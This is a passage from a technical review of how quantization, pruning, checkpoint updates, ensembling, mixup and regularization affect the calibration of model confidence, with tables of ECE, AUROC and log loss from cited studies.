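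They also compared eight models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters with their 4-bit versions on nine datasets. Quantization lowered accuracy more often than it raised ECE. Across six quantization methods, accuracy fell in 76% to 85% of the 72 model-dataset pairs, and ECE rose in 58% to 67%.

*An Underexplored Dilemma between Confidence and Calibration in Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) reports that quantizing an image classifier most easily flips its low-confidence predictions, so an overconfident network may keep its accuracy better than a well-calibrated one. Training methods that reduce overconfidence could therefore increase the accuracy lost in later compression. Temperature scaling after training would not have this side effect.

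### Whether refitting repairs the damage

*TempQuant* (Athmaram, Ma and Rao, 2026) reports that quantization spreads next-token probabilities more widely on average, much as a higher temperature would. The method counters this by choosing the sampling temperature and top-p that bring the quantized model's probabilities closest to the original's. This requires no labelled answers and gives nearly the same temperatures as tuning on labelled answers.

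The average combines opposite changes, however. Tokens whose ranking changed under quantization tend to need a higher temperature, while those whose ranking stayed the same tend to need a lower one, so a single temperature cannot suit both. Athmaram and colleagues study the quality of generated text, but a single temperature fitted for calibration would have the same limitation. Matching the original model also copies its confidence without testing it against the quantized model's accuracy. If the original model's confidence on some questions was 0.70 and quantization reduced accuracy from 70% to 65%, a perfect match would still give a confidence of 0.70.

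The clearest evidence that refitting can work comes from models that match images with text. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025), quantizing the text part of such models raised calibration error by 98%, while quantizing only the image part did less harm. Quantization often improved calibration in models trained on curated data. Retuning the number that scales the logits, a form of temperature scaling, helped most where quantization had done the most damage, and left some quantized models better calibrated than the originals.

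Thresholds for conformal prediction become outdated in a similar way. In Doula and Mühlhäuser's test with mismatched settings, eight small models ran at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5, and the worst mismatch cut coverage to 50.8%. Suppose a threshold fitted at a temperature of 2 admits every answer with a probability of at least 0.25. On a yes-or-no question, a right answer with a probability of 0.10 at temperature 1 has a probability of 0.25 at temperature 2, so the set just includes it. At temperature 0.5 its probability is 0.01, so the set excludes it. The coverage failures in the test were concentrated at low temperatures, and quantization made them worse but was not the only cause.

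Refitting under the settings in use restored the target coverage. If an operator cannot know the settings in advance, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest fitting one threshold for each combination of settings and using the most permissive one. This guarantees the target coverage under every combination the operator included, but the prediction sets are often larger than necessary.

Yang and colleagues try to prevent the damage instead, by changing the sample text that guides quantization. They add questions for which the original model scored two answers almost equally. The compressed model best preserved the original's decisions about whether a question had an answer when these added questions made up three quarters of the sample. Smaller shares and simpler selection rules worked better for ordinary multiple-choice questions.

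Their goal is fidelity to the original model, including its errors. Fidelity keeps an existing recalibration map valid, but it is not the same as good calibration. With an even mixture, ECE was worse than the original model's in 58% of combinations, the same share as with plain Wikipedia text.

### Changes within subjects

An average over a whole test can hide changes in individual subjects. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 trivia questions in 16-bit and 5-bit formats, using token probability as the confidence. Besides AUROC, he calculated the M-ratio, which divides how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones by how well the model does the task. An ideal observer with the same task performance would score 1.

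| Subject | AUROC, 16-bit | AUROC, 5-bit | M-ratio, 16-bit | M-ratio, 5-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.680 | 0.710 | 1.54 | 0.61 |
| History | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Geography | 0.668 | 0.629 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| Science | 0.643 | 0.619 | 1.44 | 1.35 |

The subjects rank in the same order by AUROC in both formats, but their orders by M-ratio are uncorrelated. Cacioli concludes that quantization changes the subjects' order by M-ratio but preserves the underlying ranking of answers. Noise could explain much of the change, though. In an earlier test of the same model in the same 5-bit format, science had the lowest M-ratio of the four subjects (0.79), and here it has the highest. Cacioli acknowledges that the ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is small.

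Because of that earlier result, he trained the model's confidence specifically on science, but this brought no improvement. He attributes the failure to diagnosing the model in one format and testing it in another. But science has the lowest AUROC in both formats, so a diagnosis based on AUROC would have led to the same training in either one. The change of format therefore does not fully explain the failure. The experiment covers one model and does not report ECE.

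### Pruned attention layers

Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers from five models that each had 32 or 36. These layers combine information from different tokens. The researchers first removed the layers that changed their input least. Across eight datasets, removing eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than 6 percentage points. On a set of easy science questions, for example, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 79.8% with eight layers removed and to 59.2% with 16 removed.

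Calibration did not follow accuracy. ECE rose for Mistral and the Llama models as more layers were pruned, and on datasets with one-word answers it sometimes fluctuated far more than accuracy did. Confidence in a one-word answer is computed from very few tokens, so averaging removes little of the noise from pruning.

For the Qwen models, ECE fell on the three datasets for classifying text as positive or negative. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that pruning lowered both confidence and accuracy and so narrowed the gap between them. A model that goes from 95% confidence and 88% accuracy to 82% and 80% has a lower ECE but is worse at the task.

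These experiments measure the damage to calibration but don't test ways to repair it. Where ECE jumps up and down as each layer is removed, a temperature fitted to one pruned model may not suit a version with one layer fewer.

### Equal accuracy with different answers

Compression can change which questions a model answers correctly while barely changing its accuracy. Developers often cite that small change in accuracy to justify compression. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports that in 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, the typical share of questions that switched between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

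Singh also compared GPTQ with AWQ, another 4-bit method, using Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. Accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, but 9.1% of the answers were right with GPTQ and wrong with AWQ, and 8.5% were the reverse. In five of eight such comparisons, using a different sample of text for quantization changed which method was more accurate.

If a model's answers change but its confidences don't, calibration gets worse even when accuracy stays the same. Take a calibrated model that gives 0.9 to half of its answers and 0.3 to the other half, for an accuracy of 60%. Suppose compression makes 8.5% of all answers newly wrong and 8.5% newly right, drawn at random from the previously right and previously wrong answers, and leaves the confidences unchanged. Accuracy is still 60%, but now 79% of the answers at 0.9 and 41% of those at 0.3 are right, so the ECE rises from zero to 0.11. In practice, low-confidence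 answers flip more often, which would reduce the calibration error at 0.9. Singh did not measure confidence, so the real effect is unknown.

His formula for the number of questions needed to certify equal accuracy depends on the share $d$ of answers that switch and on the largest acceptable difference $m$:

$$n \approx \frac{6.2\,d}{m^2}$$

With 17.7% of answers switching and a margin of 2 percentage points, this calculation gives a required sample of about 2,730 questions, but the test had 1,000. The calculation assumes that the true difference is zero, and any real difference increases the number needed. Singh audited 16 published claims of equivalence, and none stated a margin in advance.

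### Why ordinary tests hide a stale estimator

Ordinary updates also change many answers. Over the last 10% of its pre-training, the open model Olmo 3 7B's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 64.8% to 65.6%. Of the 4,960 questions, it got 289 newly right and 249 newly wrong.

Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, asked whether a confidence estimator can stay calibrated through such changes without new labels. They used published checkpoints of three open models, Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B. For the Olmo models, they trained estimators on the checkpoints at 10%, 20% and 30% of pre-training and tested them on those at 40%, 50%, 90% and 100%. For Marin, they trained on the first three of six checkpoints and tested on the last three.

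They compared three main estimators:

- Semantic confidence, which they call self-consistency, needs no training. They computed it from the probabilities of the model's ten most likely answers, grouped by meaning.
- A trained adapter makes the model rate a proposed answer from 0 to 9. It learns from labelled answers of the early checkpoints.
- An "oracle" adapter learns the same task from labelled answers of the later checkpoints, on separate questions. It shows roughly what fresh labels could achieve.

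A normal test set is a poor way to compare confidence estimators because successive checkpoints mostly answer the same questions correctly. Between the fourth and fifth Marin checkpoints, only 604 of 4,998 Jeopardy questions switched between correct and incorrect. So an estimator that has only learned which questions are hard will rank answers well for every version. Wang and colleagues showed this by reusing an early checkpoint's confidence in its own answers for later checkpoints, without looking at the later answers. AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.85.

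The proposed solution is the knowledge contrast set, which contains only questions that one checkpoint gets right and another gets wrong. Estimating question difficulty doesn't help on this set, because both checkpoints are given the same questions. Confidence copied from one checkpoint to the other is equal for both, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. To do better, an estimator has to give more confidence to the checkpoint that answers correctly.

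Selecting questions in this way distorts calibration, so the confidences need a correction. If two checkpoints are each 80% confident, and exactly one of them is right, each has a 50% chance of being the one. For confidences $p_1$ and $p_2$, the corrected value for the first is

$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)}$$

With 0.8 and 0.4, the corrected values are 0.86 and 0.14. The table shows the AUROC on Jeopardy for all test questions and for the contrast sets.

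| Estimator | Olmo 3 7B: all / contrast | Marin 8B: all / contrast | Olmo 3 32B: all / contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic confidence copied from an early checkpoint | 0.815 / 0.500 | 0.831 / 0.500 | 0.834 / 0.500 |
| More confidence for later versions, whatever the question | 0.540 / 0.633 | 0.549 / 0.735 | 0.549 / 0.653 |
| Semantic confidence | 0.873 / 0.741 | 0.886 / 0.760 | 0.893 / 0.754 |
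| Adapter trained on early checkpoints | 0.871 / 0.821 | 0.834 / 0.759 | 0.860 / 0.757 |
| Oracle adapter | 0.888 / 0.855 | 0.890 / 0.825 | 0.894 / 0.840 |

For Marin, semantic confidence nearly matches the oracle on the full set (0.886 against 0.890) but scores well below it on the contrast sets (0.760 against 0.825). There it only slightly beats a rule that just gives newer checkpoints higher confidence, which scores 0.735 because later checkpoints are right more often.

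Wang and colleagues therefore also report a measure that gives equal weight to questions the model gained and questions it lost, which removes the rule's advantage. By this measure, semantic confidence was higher for the version with the right answer about 67% of the time, and the oracle's confidence was higher for that version about 73% of the time. So semantic confidence responds to changes in knowledge, but it misses some that a trained estimator can detect.

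An isotonic regression map fitted to early checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B still worked on later ones, lowering the ECE of their semantic confidence on TriviaQA from 0.069 to below 0.02. Unlike the update in the opening example, continued pre-training probably changed the distortion little. AUROC on the contrast sets barely changed, at 0.733 before and 0.734 after. An operator who checked only ECE would conclude that confidence was still reliable after the updates.

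### Training an estimator on several checkpoints

An adapter trained on one checkpoint may rely on features that exist only in that checkpoint. Training a single adapter on several early checkpoints raised AUROC on Marin's contrast sets from 0.562 to 0.759 for Jeopardy and from 0.642 to 0.806 for TriviaQA. For the Olmo 3 models, AUROC changed by at most 0.03. In a separate experiment with oracle adapters, access to several sets of weights seemed to matter more than the additional labelled answers.

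Some of Marin's gain reflects the general rise in accuracy. With gained and lost questions weighted equally, confidence favoured the right version on 70% of Jeopardy questions, up from 62%. On TriviaQA the share stayed at 61%, so that adapter had mainly learned to give later checkpoints more confidence.

The Marin results look weaker still against another control, in which Wang and colleagues used an early checkpoint, with its adapter, to score later checkpoints' answers. On Jeopardy, this gave a contrast AUROC of 0.843, compared with 0.759 when the adapter was applied to the later checkpoints themselves. A third version of a model often rates a right answer as more plausible than a wrong one, whichever answer it would have given itself. Across the three models and two question sets, the trained adapter beat both this control and the copied confidence in only three of six cases, while semantic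 confidence beat its own controls in five.

An adapter can also transfer better to later checkpoints than to earlier ones. With Olmo 3 7B on the full TriviaQA set, an adapter trained at 10% of pre-training reached an AUROC of 0.870 on the final checkpoint, while one trained on the final checkpoint reached only 0.671 on the 10% checkpoint. This may be because features present early in training tend to persist, while an adapter trained on a late checkpoint can depend on features that earlier checkpoints lack. Operators may therefore have more need to refit the estimator after rolling a model back to an older version than after updating it.

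Good performance on the current version does not guarantee either outcome. Wang and colleagues trained adapters on two checkpoints at once, with correct labels for the first and random labels for the second. The adapters worked as well as usual on the first checkpoint and generally failed on the second.

### Judges that stay fixed while the model improves

A separate model that scores answers without using the answering model's internal features avoids the problem of those features changing. Wang and colleagues tested one built on Qwen3-8B, which takes only the question and the proposed answer as input. On TriviaQA contrast sets, its AUROC was slightly higher than the oracle's for Olmo 3 7B (0.808 against 0.795), but much lower for Marin 8B (0.704 against 0.840) and Olmo 3 32B (0.727 against 0.827).

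They attribute the good result to the judge's ability to answer many of the questions correctly itself. It could answer fewer of the questions in the stronger models' contrast sets, and it fell further behind there. A fixed judge can therefore become less useful as the model it checks improves.

All these experiments use pre-training checkpoints and short factual questions. Later stages can change confidence more abruptly. For example, SFT can change which confidence score works best. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which editing individual facts in a model left its token probabilities underconfident.

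Fresh labels help only if they come from the field where the model is used. When Wang and colleagues tested adapters trained on trivia on biomedical questions, the oracle lost most of its advantage. For Olmo 3 7B, with adapters trained on TriviaQA, contrast AUROC was 0.691 for the oracle and 0.680 for the adapter from early checkpoints. Retraining an estimator on general questions after each update would therefore do little for a model that people use mainly for medicine.

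## Averaging and softening: remedies that overshoot when combined

Many remedies for overconfidence lower a model's confidence by an amount that doesn't depend on how overconfident the model is. Suppose a model is overconfident by 0.10, and each of two remedies lowers its confidence by 0.08. Either one alone leaves it overconfident by 0.02, but the two together leave it underconfident by 0.06.

Averaging several models and training on softened labels can overshoot when combined. Nearly all the experiments on the combination used image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about language models, although the mathematics of averaging applies to both.

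### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated.

Suppose two models use independent evidence to answer the same yes-or-no questions, and "yes" is right half the time. Each model is right on 80% of the questions and always gives its answer a confidence of 0.8, so both are calibrated. When both answer "yes", each model's evidence multiplies the initially even odds by 4. The odds are then 16 to 1, so "yes" is right 94% of the time, but the average of the two confidences is still 0.8.

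When the models disagree, their average is 0.5, which is calibrated. They agree on 68% of the questions, and there the average's confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.14. The average therefore has an ECE of $0.68 \times 0.14 \approx 0.10$, although each model's own ECE is zero.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, use a measure that shows why this happens in general. If $p$ is the probability a model gives to "yes" and $y$ is 1 when "yes" is right and 0 otherwise, let

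$$D(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\bigr]$$

This is the model's Brier score minus the score it would have if its probabilities were correct. It is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For the average of two models,

$$D\!\left(\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\right) = \frac{D(p_1)+D(p_2)}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_1-p_2)^2\bigr]$$

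If both models are calibrated, only the last term remains, so the average is underconfident unless the models always give the same probability. The more their probabilities differ, the more underconfident the average is.

The same effect helps when the models are overconfident. Suppose both models in the example give 0.94 instead of 0.8 but are still right on only 80% of the questions. When they agree, the average is 0.94 and the answer is right 94% of the time. When they disagree, the average is 0.5 and either answer is right half the time. The average is therefore calibrated, although each model is overconfident by 0.14. If a developer first corrected each model's confidence to 0.8, the average would become underconfident. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) likewise attribute part of averaging's success to its tendency to spread out forecasts that are too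 narrow.

The size of the correction depends on how much evidence the models share. If both used the same evidence, their agreement would add nothing, and 0.8 would be the right confidence. If their evidence were independent, a temperature of 0.5 would correct the average exactly, turning 0.8 into 0.94 and leaving 0.5 unchanged. Real models usually fall in between, so a developer has to fit the correction to labelled data. Ranjan and Gneiting fit a curve based on the beta distribution. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), the symmetric form of this curve raises averages above 0.5 and lowers those below it.

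### Deep ensembles, label smoothing and mixup

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks that have the same design but start from different random parameters. The networks make partly different mistakes, so the average is usually more accurate than a single member. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard for the quality of uncertainty estimates, but they take a lot of compute because every member is a full network. BatchEnsemble takes less because its members share most of their parameters. Monte Carlo dropout takes even less compute to train because it uses a single network, which it runs many times with different parts switched off at random.

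Label smoothing changes the training targets instead. With ten classes and a smoothing coefficient of 0.1, the target probability for the right class drops from 1 to 0.9, and each of the others gets about 0.011. A network that memorizes its training images can then minimize its loss by predicting the right class with a confidence of 0.9. The smoothing happens to calibrate the network if it gets 90% of new images right, but makes it underconfident if it gets 97% right.

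Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". The mixing weight $\lambda$ is commonly drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, so the larger of the two labels averages 0.75. The network is rarely trained on a clean image with a target close to 1, so its confidence on clean images tends to be lower.

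### Mixup and ensembles together

*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) tested the combination on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. BatchEnsemble and deep ensembles used four members, and Monte Carlo dropout used 20 passes. The table also includes the paper's correction, a class-dependent version of mixup.

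| Images and ensemble | ECE, no mixup | ECE, mixup | ECE, corrected mixup | Accuracy (none / mixup / corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BatchEnsemble | 0.018 | 0.064 | 0.012 | 96.2 / 97.0 / 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10, deep ensemble | 0.008 | 0.062 | 0.019 | 96.7 / 97.1 / 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100, BatchEnsemble | 0.028 | 0.097 | 0.023 | 81.9 / 83.1 / 83.0% |
| CIFAR-100, deep ensemble | 0.021 | 0.094 | 0.052 | 82.7 / 83.9 / 83.7% |
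| ImageNet, BatchEnsemble | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 77.0 / 77.5 / 77.4% |

Mixup raised accuracy every time, but on the CIFAR datasets it also multiplied ECE by three to eight. Monte Carlo dropout showed the same pattern on those datasets. Wen and colleagues count ImageNet as another case, but ECE rose only from 0.020 to 0.021 there, which is too small a change to support that.

On CIFAR-100, both the single network and the BatchEnsemble were overconfident without mixup. With mixup, the single network was underconfident and the ensemble even more so. Rahaman and Thiery measured the same sequence in networks trained on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images:

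| Training and prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Brier (sum over ten classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no mixup | 63.7% | 0.207 | 0.556 |
| One network, mixup | 66.5% | 0.070 | 0.463 |
| Average of 30 networks, mixup | 70.7% | 0.139 | 0.431 |
| The same, with a temperature fitted to the average | 69.9% | 0.033 | 0.414 |

Mixup alone cut calibration error by two thirds, and averaging then doubled what was left. The Brier score still improved, so averaging reduced refinement error by more than it increased calibration error. In a related test, averaging four networks raised ECE from 0.073 to 0.124, and going from four to 15 added only 0.015.

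### Diagnosis and a class-dependent correction

Wen and colleagues argue that mixup confuses ambiguity in the data with the model's lack of knowledge. These images are rarely ambiguous, but softened labels train the network to predict as if they were. In a single overconfident network, this compensates for missing knowledge that its predictions would not otherwise reflect. In an ensemble, disagreement among the members already lowers confidence where knowledge is missing, so the softened labels lower it a second time.

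They tested this explanation in two ways. Label smoothing also worsened the calibration of ensembles on CIFAR-10, especially with coefficients of 0.2 or more. AugMix, which distorts training images but leaves their labels alone, did much less harm. BatchEnsemble with AugMix had an ECE of 0.010 on CIFAR-10, which rose to 0.017 when they added mixup.

Softened labels cannot be the whole cause, because in one of their results AugMix alone, which doesn't soften labels, raised the ECE of deep ensembles on CIFAR-100 from 0.021 to 0.051. The theorem suggests that any training method that brings the members close to calibration, whether or not it changes the labels, leaves no overconfidence for averaging to offset.

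The correction applies mixup only to classes on which the model is overconfident. After each epoch, it compares average confidence with accuracy for each class on held-out images, and a class gets mixup in the next epoch only if its confidence is at least as high as its accuracy. With BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10, cats and dogs got mixup in more than 80% of the 250 epochs, while cars and ships got it in fewer than 10%.

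This kept nearly all the extra accuracy and gave BatchEnsemble a lower ECE than it had without mixup. It only partly fixed the calibration of deep ensembles, whose ECE on CIFAR-100 was still more than twice as high as without mixup. Wen and colleagues leave a full fix to future work.

Ordinary mixup that harms an ensemble's calibration on clean data can improve it under distribution shift. On CIFAR-100 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, BatchEnsemble had an ECE of 0.191 without mixup, 0.088 with it and 0.089 with the corrected version. Models tend to become overconfident on corrupted images, and underconfidence on clean images can offset this. Whether it helps depends on the shift. When Rahaman and Thiery added one kind of noise to CIFAR-10 images, the average of their mixup networks still had a much higher ECE than a single network (0.151 against 0.066). A developer who knows only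 that the data will change can't tell whether the underconfidence will help.

### Recalibrating before or after averaging

Rahaman and Thiery also compared averaging before temperature scaling with averaging after it. They trained networks on the full CIFAR-100 training set without mixup, so the labels were not softened.

| Procedure | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, as trained | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 | 0.411 |
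| Average of these | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.78 | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Average of these | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.86 | 0.331 |
| Average of the original networks, then one temperature | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.77 | 0.303 |

The recalibrated networks were the best-calibrated members, but averaging them gave the worst-calibrated predictions. The top probability of an average can't exceed the average of the members' top probabilities. The recalibrated networks had an accuracy of 70.8% and an ECE of 0.021, so their mean confidence was at most about 73%. Their average could not be more confident than that, but it was right 78.4% of the time. When members are calibrated, averaging them makes the result underconfident by at least as much as it improves accuracy.

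Another procedure gives all members the same temperature, chosen to minimize the loss of their average. The members then stay slightly overconfident and the average is nearly calibrated, as with the two models that gave 0.94. Rahaman and Thiery found that this worked about as well as the simpler method of averaging first and then applying a temperature.

The fitted temperature was below 1 in all their experiments, so a developer who rules out temperatures below 1 as a safeguard would block the correction an ensemble needs. A held-out set that is too small is still a risk. With only 50 images, the ECE of 0.033 in the earlier table had a standard deviation of 0.019.

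Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, recommend the opposite order for a different kind of ensemble. They combine a standard model, which is more accurate on familiar data, with a robust model, which is trained or adapted to be more accurate on shifted data. The two can differ greatly in overconfidence, and the more overconfident one then dominates the average.

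Suppose the standard model gives answer A a probability of 0.99, although it is right on only 60% of such questions. The robust model is calibrated and gives answer B a probability of 0.70 and A the other 0.30. A is the top answer after averaging, with $(0.99 + 0.30)/2 = 0.645$. If a developer first corrects the 0.99 to 0.60, A's average falls to 0.45 and B becomes the top answer. Temperature scaling after averaging could not make this switch, because it never changes the top answer.

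Kumar and colleagues calibrated each model on familiar data only and then averaged their predictions. Over 14 datasets, accuracy under shift was 74.7% with calibration and 73.1% without it. On familiar data, accuracy was 90.0% with calibration and 89.4% without it. Weighting the models to maximize accuracy on familiar data gave 72.1% under shift.

The ensemble's benefit over the robust model depends on the type of shift. On 11 datasets with natural shifts, such as photographs from new places, the ensemble reached 74.5% and the robust model 72.3%. In the other three, a cue such as the background of a bird photograph pointed to the wrong answer after the shift, and the ensemble did worse than the robust model. Over all 14 datasets, the robust model reached 74.6%, almost the same as the ensemble.

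These results concern accuracy, so they do not conflict with those of Rahaman and Thiery. If the members differ only in their random starting point, they are about equally overconfident, and it is better to average them before calibrating. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which calibrating such members separately did not help. If the members come from different kinds of training, calibrating each one first keeps the most overconfident from dominating the average. The average then needs to be recalibrated too, since the theorem still applies to it.

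### Averages of language models

Wen and colleagues did not run experiments on text, which they name as a question for later work. Two of Kumar and colleagues' datasets are text. In one, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in the other, whether a comment is toxic. Both datasets contain a misleading cue that reverses under shift, and on both, the ensemble's accuracy under shift was between those of its two members. These are classification tasks with a few fixed labels, which are very different from a chat model's free-form answers.

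The theorem covers any probabilities for the same event, including several language models' stated confidences in one proposed answer. Averaging should help if preference tuning has made all the models overconfident, but it should make the result underconfident if training has calibrated each model's stated confidence, as RLCR aims to do. The same applies to samples pooled from several wordings of a question.

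The correction is probably smaller for language models than in the example with independent evidence, because they learn from much of the same text and may share mistakes. If two models both give 0.8 for the same reasons, raising the average to 0.94 would make it overconfident. Merging models by averaging their parameters, rather than their predictions, produces one new network, and the theorem does not determine whether its predictions are calibrated.

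## What a later stage can and cannot repair

Rahaman and Thiery's best-calibrated networks produced their worst-calibrated average, so choosing networks by their individual calibration would have been a mistake. Choosing a training method this way can also be a mistake when the later stage is recalibration, which can remove calibration error but not refinement error. Developers should therefore judge a training method by the loss that remains after the later stages.

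Other remedies can still reduce some refinement error. Berta and colleagues divide this error into grouping loss, which arises when a model gives the same confidence to cases with different chances of being right, and irreducible loss, which even the best possible model would incur. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, but half of its answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 30% chance. Its Brier score is 0.24. If nothing in the questions could further distinguish the answers within either half, 0.15 of this score is irreducible loss and 0.09 is grouping loss.

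Whether a later stage can reduce grouping loss depends on the information it works from:

| Later stage | Works from | Can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression | The model's output | Calibration error |
| Recalibration that also uses internal activations | The output and the network's internal state | Calibration error, and grouping loss if the internal state separates the cases |
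| Averaging | The outputs of several networks | Grouping loss, though it can add calibration error |
| Further training | New examples, with all parameters free to change | Both, though it can also increase both |

### Regularization before recalibration

Regularization adds something to training that keeps a network from fitting its examples too closely. Several forms of it also lower confidence. Wang, Feng and Zhang, in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), tested whether their benefit lasts once a developer recalibrates. They compared ordinary log loss with three alternatives:

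- label smoothing, which softens the training targets
- a penalty on the size of the logits
- focal loss, which multiplies the log loss on each example by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability of the right class, so that examples the network already handles well count for less

They trained image classifiers on house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a text classifier on 20 Newsgroups, a set of forum posts sorted by topic. The table gives ECE before and after temperature scaling.

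| Data | Log loss | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.030 → 0.007 | 0.018 → 0.014 | 0.019 → 0.012 | 0.010 → 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.064 → 0.010 | 0.027 → 0.025 | 0.029 → 0.027 | 0.030 → 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.195 → 0.014 | 0.023 → 0.014 | 0.081 → 0.039 | 0.023 → 0.021 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.208 → 0.031 | 0.059 → 0.052 | 0.133 → 0.027 | 0.038 → 0.038 |

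Before scaling, ordinary training had the worst ECE on every dataset. After scaling, it had the best on SVHN and CIFAR-10, tied with label smoothing on CIFAR-100, and came second to the logit penalty on 20 Newsgroups. The regularized networks even had an advantage, because Wang and colleagues chose each regularizer's strength by its ECE on the test data. Focal loss also reduced accuracy substantially, from 72.9% to 59.2% on 20 Newsgroups.

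Wang and colleagues attribute the result to a loss of information. A network usually learns easy examples early and hard ones late. Wang and colleagues therefore recorded when the network learned each training image and compared the largest logits of images learned at different times. With ordinary training, these logits covered a wide range. Label smoothing and the logit penalty compressed them into a narrow range where images learned early were hard to tell from those learned late. The regularizers seem to have lowered average confidence to the level of average accuracy without matching confidence to the difficulty of each image.

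ECE after temperature scaling is not a clean test of this explanation, because fitting a single temperature may also leave calibration error behind. Wang and colleagues' results with histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of held-out answers of similar confidence, suggest that this happened. On CIFAR-10, binning cut the label-smoothed network's ECE to 0.009, compared with 0.007 for ordinary training. Most of the gap left after temperature scaling was therefore calibration error that a more flexible map could remove. Ordinary training still had the lowest ECE after binning on all four datasets, but often by a small margin. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, found that the ranking of recalibration methods depends heavily on the calibration measure, another reason not to rely on small differences in ECE.

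Studies of failure prediction, which uses low confidence to pick out wrong answers, test the loss of information more directly. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng et al.) found that most calibration methods were useless or harmful for this purpose. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2024) reports that most confidence estimation methods also harm error detection.

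Making a network more overconfident does not always improve its calibration after temperature scaling. Wang and colleagues tried an inverse focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the network is already confident about and usually made it more overconfident. After temperature scaling, networks trained with this loss had a lower ECE than ordinarily trained ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On SVHN ordinary training was better, and on 20 Newsgroups a mild version of the original focal loss was best.

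Recalibration also has practical advantages over changing the training method. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *h-calibration* that changing the training method requires retraining the model and often lowers its accuracy. Temperature scaling requires no retraining and does not lower accuracy.

### Which training gains survive

In *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, Horowitz and Gal (2026) compared eight training methods on eleven combinations of data and network, before and after recalibration. They judged the methods mainly by log loss, which reflects refinement error as well as calibration error. One of the eight, their own NeSCal, finds the training examples that a partly trained network represents most similarly and penalizes the network for giving them different predictions.

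Suppose two similar images each have a 70% chance of being classified correctly, but the network gives them confidences of 0.85 and 0.75. Recalibration can remove the average overconfidence of 0.10, which both share. It can't remove the remaining difference, which is noise, because no strictly increasing map can send both confidences to 0.70. If training first brings both to 0.80, a single map can then lower both to 0.70. Horowitz and Gal prove a version of this for pairs of examples, showing that averaging their confidences helps only where their errors differ and can't remove an error they share.

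The table shows log loss before and after temperature scaling for four of the methods. WideResNet and ResNet-50 are two designs of image classifier.

| Data and network | Ordinary log loss | Label smoothing | Focal loss | NeSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.197 → 0.158 | 0.184 → 0.183 | 0.157 → 0.157 | 0.175 → 0.157 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.207 → 0.186 | 0.229 → 0.219 | 0.182 → 0.181 | 0.184 → 0.170 |
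| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.879 → 0.807 | 0.839 → 0.837 | 0.768 → 0.768 | 0.776 → 0.761 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.878 → 0.849 | 0.897 → 0.895 | 0.846 → 0.845 | 0.803 → 0.794 |
| 20 Newsgroups, text network | 0.813 → 0.731 | 0.641 → 0.636 | 0.785 → 0.707 | 0.802 → 0.729 |

With WideResNet, label smoothing was better than ordinary training before scaling but worse afterwards on both datasets, while on 20 Newsgroups it kept a large advantage after scaling. Focal loss also remained better than ordinary training in all five rows, though only slightly on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet, but it did much worse on two of the three tabular datasets. Regularization therefore does not always waste information that recalibration could have used, and its effect has to be measured for each task.

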